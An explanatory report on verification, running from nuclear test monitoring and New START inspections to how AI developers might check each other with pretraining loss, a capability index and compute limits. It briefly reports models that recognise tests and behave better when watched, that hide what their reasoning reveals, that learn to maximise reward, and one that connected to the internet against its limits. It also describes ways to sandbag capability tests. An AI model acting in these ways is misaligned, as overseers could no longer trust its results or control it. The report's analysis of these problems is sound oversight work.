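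The cable also picks up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, and a detailed analysis of that pulse would reveal how the bomb was designed and how well it worked. The protocol therefore allowed the host to operate "anti-intrusiveness devices" that could interrupt the signal.

The visitors could use CORRTEX on any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, a third of the limit, so a host could not escape measurement by slightly understating a test's yield. If the host held fewer than two such tests in any of the first five years, the visitors could instead measure two of its largest tests below that threshold. These measurements kept both teams in practice and gave them data to calibrate their seismic stations.

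### New START: a list, a number and a visit

The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. It relied on repeated visits to check a list that kept changing. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* describes a massive, regular exchange of data, with each side making up to 18 inspections of declared facilities a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, undeployed missiles had to stay at specified sites and carry "unique identifiers".

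Each of these measures would have been weak without the others. Suppose the list places missile 417 in a depot. If inspectors find 417 in a silo, or find a missile in the depot whose number is not on the list, they have caught a false declaration without searching the whole country. The host could pass off an undeclared missile as a declared one if the missiles had no numbers, and inspectors could not check the list without visits. If the host could not predict where the inspectors would go, eighteen visits could deter cheating at many bases, because any of them might be chosen.

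The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that President Putin halted access in 2023. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

During the visits, inspectors counted the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Satellites can see silos and submarines but cannot count those warheads. In three consecutive annual reports after the visits ended, the State Department found no sign of a Russian breakout from the treaty's main limits but could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the department's assessment that Russia may have exceeded this limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

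The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia had offered to respect the numerical limits for another year, but without verification. The United States would have been unable to check the part of that commitment that requires inspections to verify.

### Leaving an instrument on someone else's premises

Inspectors cannot stay at every site all year, so they often leave equipment behind, in buildings that the host controls.

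The simplest such device is a seal, which shows whether someone has opened a container but does not stop them from opening it. A good seal has a feature that is very hard to copy, such as a random pattern of scratches that the inspectors photographed when they attached it. Between visits, a camera can monitor the container. The camera sits inside a case that shows or records any attempt to open the case.

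A camera may also send its pictures over the host's network, where the host could alter them. To make any alteration detectable, the camera can attach a digital signature, a code that it calculates from the picture and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. The host can read every picture to confirm that it reveals nothing else, but cannot forge one.

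A valid signature proves that the picture has not been altered since the camera signed it, but not that the camera was looking at the real container rather than a photograph of it. Seals and cameras therefore work best when they overlap, so that a host who wants to cheat must defeat several devices at once. If the devices fail, even by accident, the inspectors no longer know what happened while they were away. Geelhood (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authentication*, points out that trust in the monitoring system determines how often inspectors have to measure everything again.

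### A box that answers only yes or no

Sometimes the measurement itself is secret. The radiation from a warhead reveals much about its design, so no host will let a foreign inspector read the detector. An *information barrier* is a closed system that takes the full measurement and shows only an agreed answer, such as a green light if the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* stresses that the system's design need not be secret, even though the data inside it are. Both sides can then study how it works.

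The host has to trust that the box won't collect secrets, and the inspector has to trust that its result is genuine. Tolk (2007) uses the standard terms, *certification* for the process that satisfies the host and *authentication* for the one that satisfies the inspector. These aims conflict. A box built by the host might contain a hidden switch that turns the light green, while one built by the inspector might contain a hidden memory. Each side wants to be the last to examine the box before use, because whoever handles it last could tamper with it. The less the box displays, the fewer clues the inspector has that something is wrong.

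Engineers have tried having each side supply part of the measuring device. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a design in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also brings its own unit for reading the result.

Another approach gives the inspector nothing secret to read. Princeton Alumni Weekly describes sending neutrons through two objects, a reference warhead and the item under inspection, while detectors behind them count how many get through. The host loads counts into the detectors beforehand, and the inspector decides at random which detector goes behind which object.

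Suppose 640 neutrons pass through a genuine warhead and the host has loaded each detector with 360. Both detectors finish at 1,000, so the inspector learns that the objects match but learns nothing about the 640. A fake that lets 700 neutrons through would finish at 1,060. The host could load 300 into the detector meant for the fake, but if the inspector swaps the detectors, the totals are 1,060 and 940. The trick works half the time in one round and once in 32 attempts over five rounds. Real counts vary a little by chance, so the totals would only be close to 1,000. The inspector also needs some other reason to believe that the reference warhead is genuine.

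These methods have mostly been tested in laboratories and exercises, so it is unclear how well they would work between parties that really distrust each other. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* describes one system that American agencies tested on real warheads and components. But New START inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, and never measured a warhead. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* reviews decades of work and still describes it as a challenge to give both sides the same level of assurance at the same time.

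### When joint collection is worth its price

The two AI developers from the earlier examples face a version of the Kazakh problem. To check whether A had broken its limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, B needed to know the rate of use of A's chips, which only A could estimate. A and B could calibrate A's data centre together by running an agreed job whose FLOP both can calculate and reading a jointly sealed electricity meter before and after. If a job of 10²⁴ FLOP uses 970 megawatt-hours, a run at the limit should use about 97,000. A could cheat by running the test job wastefully, which would make its later runs look smaller than they were, so B would need a say in how the job runs. Measuring the chips' work more directly would require the kind of secure computing that developers are exploring for evaluations of AI models.

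Joint collection requires both sides to know where and when the activity takes place. It can correct a misleading figure for a declared test or data centre, but it does not reveal an undeclared one. Joint collection works better when each side both hosts and visits, because neither will then demand access that it would refuse to give. But a refusal by one side quickly brings a refusal by the other, as happened under New START. The parties also need somewhere to take complaints about a broken seal or a delayed visit. New START had a standing commission for this, which the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, called "all-important".

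Joint measurement can place a heavy burden on the host. For a single nuclear test, the protocol allowed up to 35 foreign staff, or 45 if the arrangement was unusual. The visitors could spend up to 21 days surveying the holes and taking samples. If the host moved a test after the visitors had announced their plans, it might have to wait another 180 days. It also had to drill an extra hole hundreds of metres deep and keep the bomb's container within certain dimensions, which restricted its experiments. The Office of Technology Assessment expected foreign staff to be present for about ten weeks, with chances to observe the preparations. American weapons laboratories judged these conditions manageable for the tests they had planned over the next few years.

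Because joint measurement is demanding, governments may be tempted to settle for a show of it. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) discusses measures that reassure people without providing real security. It acknowledges that they are easier to negotiate and can serve as a first step, since they at least give inspectors access. The danger is that the parties stop there and nobody examines the seals closely.

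Joint collection is less of a burden if the parties need it only once. The rock under Kazakhstan does not change, so a few jointly measured explosions could have calibrated seismic stations for good. The Office of Technology Assessment saw no need to keep using the intrusive method after that. But the number of warheads on a missile can change between visits, and the American estimates became less certain within a few years of the last inspection. The calibration of a data centre falls between these two cases. The conversion from electricity to FLOP would hold until A installed new chips or found a more efficient way to use the old ones, and then B would have to come back.

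## Can AI developers agree on a common measure of capability?

B could learn from a calibrated data centre how much computation A performed, but not how capable the resulting model is, which is what B really wants to know. Developers faced this problem in earnest after 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry should slow down. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google backed the call the same day. To slow down together, they would need a measure of progress that each company accepts when its rivals report it.

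Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure of capability on 22 November. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that the measure was useful but could not be the only basis for a limit.

### What pretraining loss measures

A language model processes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model on a vast body of text so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. The *pretraining loss* measures how well this has worked. For a text of *N* tokens,

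loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

where Σ adds up the terms for all *N* tokens.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50, 80 and 10 per cent. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the average of these, 1.07, is the loss. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here 2.9, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity". A model that always faced 2.9 equally likely tokens would have the same perplexity.

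Developers measure the loss on *held-out* text, which they keep out of the training data. Otherwise a model could score well on text it had memorised.

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki's post for OpenAI gives losses on a held-out part of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for recent models. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token has risen from 37 per cent to more than 45.

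Pachocki associates this seemingly small gain with large jumps in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve them one after another. Nobody could have predicted that this would happen at 0.76. He expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them.

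He prefers loss to ordinary tests mainly because it is informative for both GPT-2 and GPT-4. Most modern tests would be far too hard for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had come close to the maximum score on most tests from GPT-2's day. Loss also measures progress in the same way whether people or AI systems do the research.

He proposes that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The parties would then set the next limit and milestone.

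PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. According to Infobae, a follow-up by OpenAI's leaders on 30 November didn't name a referee either. So the proposal has an indicator but lacks most of what A and B would need to check each other. The milestone is as vague as the 20 per cent pledge was. Someone has to decide when a successor to today's monitors exists, and a company eager to continue would be tempted to decide early.

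Pachocki concedes that loss has four weaknesses as a measure of capability. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their loss values are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It does not capture advances made after pretraining, especially the reasoning that models learn to write out. Nobody knows how low loss can go, because part of any text is unpredictable.

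The limits are hard to space because the floor is unknown. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 removes a third of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger leaps.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own losses in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds that loss covers a broad range of abilities in a single number, stays useful for longer than ordinary tests, and is available before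 the later and possibly riskier stages of training. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning.

His first objection concerns *reinforcement learning*, the stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earns a reward. It can make a model far more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

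| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their index values rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

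These figures show that a limit based on loss alone would not work. Pachocki conceded this weakness and asked for other measurements as well, so he was not quite proposing such a limit. A rule that stops any model with a loss below 0.88 *or* an index above 145 would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. The two companies' positions on this point are closer than the headlines made them seem.

Kaplan also thinks loss is too easy to game. Under a limit, a developer wants its loss to look high. It could shorten the last phase of pretraining, when the adjustments to the model shrink and the loss usually drops. It could also train the model partly on some goal other than predicting the next token, or neglect the format in which the test text appears. Reinforcement learning might later recover the lost performance. No customer pays for a low pretraining loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing.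 To look worse on a broad index of abilities, it would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and an auditor is more likely to notice a false report.

That argument works best for models already on sale. The limits would matter most for models that a company uses only internally, which have no customers to disappoint. A could test such a model with poor instructions or too little time to reason, report a modest index value, and then use the model at its full capability in its own research.

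### Would a limit on loss make models less safe?

If developers are not allowed to improve pretraining, Kaplan expects them to take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reward-based training environments, and a flaw in just one can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

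As evidence, he cites an automated audit of four models that went through the later stages of training at around the same time. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger pretrained models therefore seemed better behaved.

The audit covered only four models, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better under observation, as Volkswagen's engines did in emissions tests. The audit also compared larger models with smaller ones, so its scores have little bearing on the choice a limit would force between more pretraining and more reinforcement learning.

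OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. He replies that better pretraining will also improve the AI systems that monitor for misconduct.

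Each company can therefore point to a real danger in the stage of training that the other would leave unrestricted. The most useful evidence would come from comparing how well people can oversee two equally capable models, one with more pretraining and one with more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would instead combine the loss with an index of finished models' capability, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed in September to publish how much of the research AI carries out and how well people oversee its actions. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and a wait of some days before a company uses a powerful new internal model for research into better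 models.

Neither company seems to have simply chosen the measure that favours it. On the published figures, a limit on the capability index would stop Anthropic first. Its best internal model scored 186.3 in November, compared with 179.4 for its best released model and 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and had no index value for OpenAI's newest internal model.

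### How the capability index works

Individual tests of AI models, called benchmarks, wear out within one to three years as models approach full marks. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines nearly 40 of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a method similar to those that examiners use when pupils sit different papers. A model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. That sounds circular, but a computer can search for the capabilities and difficulties that together best fit all the scores. In simplified form,

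expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two fixed points set the scale, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

Suppose *a* is 0.1 and two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73 per cent on the easier one and 27 per cent on the harder one. If another model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50 per cent, its capability is 150. This is how the index can compare models that never took the same test.

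A capability index becomes imprecise when models outgrow its benchmarks. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, a model rated 180 on the index should score 95 per cent and one rated 190 should score 98. With only three percentage points between them, a few badly worded questions could decide whether a model is over the limit. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's reporting, says that the difficulty of most benchmarks is already below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. It adds that different reasonable selections of benchmarks can make the same model look stronger or weaker.

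If developer A has a say in which benchmarks are used, it could lower its score on the index without changing its model by arguing for benchmarks on which the model does badly. It could also hold back effort during the test. Advertising gives some protection against this, since A can hardly boast to customers about a high score and report a low one to B. But that protection doesn't extend to A's internal models, because A doesn't advertise them.

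Companies can also build their own versions of the index. Anthropic's version adds many benchmarks that outsiders cannot see. At first Anthropic showed the results only in a graph, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes extracting the values from it. The public and internal versions agree fairly well on older models. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06, and Anthropic puts them at 142.5 and 149. Even so, o3 would exceed a limit of 148 on Anthropic's scale but not on the public one.

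*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, received funding from Google DeepMind, whose models such a limit would cover. The code is public, so rival developers can at least check the calculation.

### Why did loss fall so fast in 2026?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's figures two days after they appeared. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Few models have been released since February, so the multiple is uncertain. 机器之心 gives METR's range as about four to ten times.

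OpenAI's newest internal model, which METR left out of the fit, had a loss of 0.732 in November. Pachocki expects new surprises to begin at a loss of 0.70. The next model would reach that level in about two and a half months at the 2026 rate, or in almost a year and a half at the old rate. Developers would have to agree on a first limit quickly for it to matter.

Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has already contributed to the design of the newest models. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

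Cotra and colleagues also consider what other data would help to interpret the change. OpenAI published losses for only one text, which is an obvious gap. If the same models also improved sharply on other texts, such as unpublished novels or medical notes, the acceleration would be hard to dismiss as a quirk of OpenAI's code.

METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index. The reverse happened in 2024, when the index accelerated while OpenAI's loss barely moved. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the index to April of that year, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A given fall in loss therefore does not correspond to a fixed gain in index points. One possible reason for the mismatch in 2026 is that the index is running out of hard benchmarks, in which case the loss would be the better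 guide. Another is that better pretraining takes time to improve finished models.

### Why two companies' values cannot be compared

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own text and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's Claude 1, from March 2023, had a much better loss (0.313) than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026 (0.761), but it was obviously not the better model.

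Part of the problem is the size of the tokens. A long token contains more text and is harder to predict. Parties can correct for this by converting the loss to *bits per byte*, where a byte is roughly one character of English text:

bits per byte = loss / (0.693 × bytes per token)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose A reports a loss of 0.90 per token with tokens that average 4 bytes, and B reports 0.80 per token with tokens that average 3 bytes. A's result is about 0.325 bits per byte and B's is about 0.385. A predicts the text better, even though its loss per token is higher.

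The same problem can distort one company's curve. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, the uncorrected figures would understate the progress made around 2024, but this would not explain a sudden fall two years later.

Two companies can compare their models directly when they share both the text and the tokens. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's held-out code with OpenAI's permission, and the model scored 0.819, close to the score of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this access a special case. He suggested using bits per byte and new test texts for wider comparisons.

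Bits per byte cannot correct for differences in training data. A model that has read a lot of code similar to OpenAI's will predict OpenAI's code well, even if it is no better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026) faced this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they combined training methods and data collections from different years. Because the training data varied, they could not compare the resulting models by their loss on a fixed text, so they used ten simple benchmarks. In their small-scale experiments, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data matter this much at the frontier too, the choice of test text could easily determine which company appears to be ahead.

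### What a shared test would need

A and B would first need a text that neither has an advantage in predicting. A mixture of code, prose in several languages and scientific writing would be fairer than one company's files, but A and B would still have to bargain over the proportions.

The text must also be long enough to distinguish models with similar losses. Suppose the losses on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 2. With 10,000 tokens, the average loss has a standard error of 0.02, not much less than the gap of 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's newest internal model. With a million tokens, the standard error is 0.002. In practice, the losses on neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the parties would need more tokens.

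Both companies must be unable to train on the text. Under a limit, A wants its model to look weak, and if A knew the text, it could train the model to predict that text badly. An honest developer could also train on a leaked copy by accident, which would make its model look stronger, and the developer could seem to have crossed a limit that it had respected.

The surest proof that a model has not seen a text is that the text was written after the model was trained. A could finish pretraining and deposit a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. The tester would then commission or collect new writing and run the test. This does not prevent the tricks with the last phase of pretraining, because those change the model before A takes the fingerprint.

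New texts vary in difficulty, so the parties need a fixed point of comparison. They could run an old, publicly available model on each text. If it scores 0.50 bits per byte on the first year's text and 0.52 on the second year's, the new text is about 4 per cent harder, and they could raise a limit from 0.300 to 0.312. The correction is approximate, because a text can be harder for an old model without being harder for a new one.

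Finally, someone has to run the test. If A runs it, B has to trust the score A reports, and if B runs it, A has to hand an unreleased model to a competitor. An outside tester could work on A's premises, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit embedded evaluators. The tester would still need proof that the model being tested is the one A actually uses.

### Compute as the alternative

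Compute is much easier to check than capability, as the data centre examples showed. Developers also have to plan the number of operations in advance, so compute can inform a decision before a training run begins, whereas a capability index can be calculated only once the model exists.

But a limit on the compute of single runs has become a poor limit on capability. On the day of Kaplan's reply, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some far less. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A and B set their limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, so both could have kept their promise and still built some of the most capable models in the world.

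California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, use the same numerical threshold to decide which models they cover. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume more capable AI comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to reasoning methods instead.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and expects this to bring more of its own models under the rules, so the proposal was not obviously self-serving. But a lower threshold helps only for a while. If the two gains that Patel and Han measured multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, nearly doubling each year. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold would lose its effect in less than four years. The parties could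 write a yearly reduction into the agreement, though they would have to guess its size.

Developers could also agree to limit all the compute that a company uses to make models more capable, instead of the compute in each run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and reinforcement learning consume so much of it. Defining what counts is difficult. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape it, and that reasonable experts would mostly agree on. Counting everything a company does would meet both tests, but would also penalise safety research. They therefore allow some exceptions, but would rather count harmless work as capability work than exempt capability work as harmless.

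### May competitors agree to slow down?

Developers would face a legal problem even with a perfect measure. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to improve a product can resemble such an agreement. Six days after Amodei's call in September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, which they said would limit improvements to the products they pay for.

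Good intentions are a weaker defence than one might expect. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court answered that if competition is harmful in some industry, the argument for an exception should be made to Congress.

The companies would also gain commercially from a joint slowdown. Infobae points out that a developer that slows down alone loses customers, while the companies say that those that slow down together do not. It also reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about US$50 billion a year, while four of its contracts for computing power total about US$710 billion.

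There is also evidence that the companies are sincere. OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models for 11 days in September after one of them connected to the internet, which it should not have been able to do. OpenAI says the pause made it less competitive. Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, though no such incident prompted the delay. Four days after the lawsuit, both companies released cheaper models, which a cartel would be unlikely to do, although being accused of forming one gave them good reason to.

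If each company publishes its loss and sets its own limit, it may be acting independently, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as something developers could adopt individually. But "common" limits that every developer promises its rivals not to cross are much closer to an agreement. Private exchanges of sensitive data between competitors can also cause problems, which is a reason to send the figures to the public or an independent auditor instead.

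Legislation would be safer for the companies, because each would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. Amodei's proposals of 30 November set out principles for such a law, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve the next one. A waiting period does not require anyone to measure capability precisely, but someone still has to decide which models are powerful enough to trigger it.

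## What can outsiders learn from what AI developers publish?

For now, most outsiders have to judge AI developers by what they publish, such as safety reports, blog posts and filings for investors. In the running example, B would have A's declaration and nothing to compare it with.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept the commitments.

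In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to answer the title's question using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. One commitment, on *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

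Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, which required 480 judgements. Two researchers made each judgement separately and agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team then settled the rest. About half of the final answers were yes, so random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. The researchers' rate of agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

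| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 50% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% |

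These averages come from the preprint. The later version by Wang and colleagues gives 17 per cent for weight security in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The higher figure cannot be right. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, so the other five could have earned at most 10 of the 48 points, or 20.8 per cent.

In the later version, OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50 each, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 53 per cent. The preprint had given Microsoft 83 per cent, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little.

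### What does a zero mean?

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence for it. A zero could therefore mean either that the company lacked the practice or that it had not published it. Seven of the eight commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, and describing defences against theft in detail may weaken them.

How much outsiders can learn from a score of zero depends on how often companies publish what they do. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have a certain practice, and companies without it never claim to have it. If only a fifth of the 50 publish evidence, 90 companies score zero, and 40 of those (44 per cent) have the practice, which is only slightly below the 50 per cent among all companies. If nine-tenths publish evidence, 55 companies score zero and only 5 of them (9 per cent) have the practice.

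The low score for weight security is weak evidence of how secure the weights are. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero, is more worrying because a reward works only if people know about it.

A point does not prove good conduct either. Many companies earned full scores for marking AI-generated images and audio because their models produced neither. Companies whose models did produce them averaged about 84 per cent. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had all joined the same government consortium. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

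The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories scored 69 per cent on average, and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored about 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as completion, and that companies report publicly on each commitment, perhaps after six months.

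### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish *safety frameworks*, documents that set out which risks a company will test for, which results it would consider too dangerous, and what it will do if a model produces them. A framework gives outsiders a specific rule to compare with the company's conduct.

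What developers publish is sometimes enough to reveal a problem. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher describes a safety framework that the developer xAI published in August 2025, six months late. Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a group that tracks such policies and campaigns for stricter ones. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could question the release only because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

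Other cases depend on facts that only the company has. In February 2026 Google released an update to its Gemini 3 Deep Think system that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because the system ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had carried out further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model. The timing is consistent with that, but outsiders cannot check which model the system was using.

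A company can also rewrite its framework. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without having fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise. A document linked from its website showed the change, but the main list of revisions did not mention it. Outsiders therefore need to keep old versions of a framework and compare them with the new ones.

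In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare models incapable of dangerous tasks. He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a company that writes its own threshold and tests its own models will face this pressure whenever a result is close to the threshold.

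### From promises to reporting duties

California and New York then turned the frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law also protects employees who report dangers, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the binding AI Act.

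| | Who writes the standard | Who holds the evidence | What an authority may demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The company | The company | Nothing |
| SB 53 | The company, on topics the law lists | The company, which must keep unredacted copies for five years | A public framework and model reports, notice of serious incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
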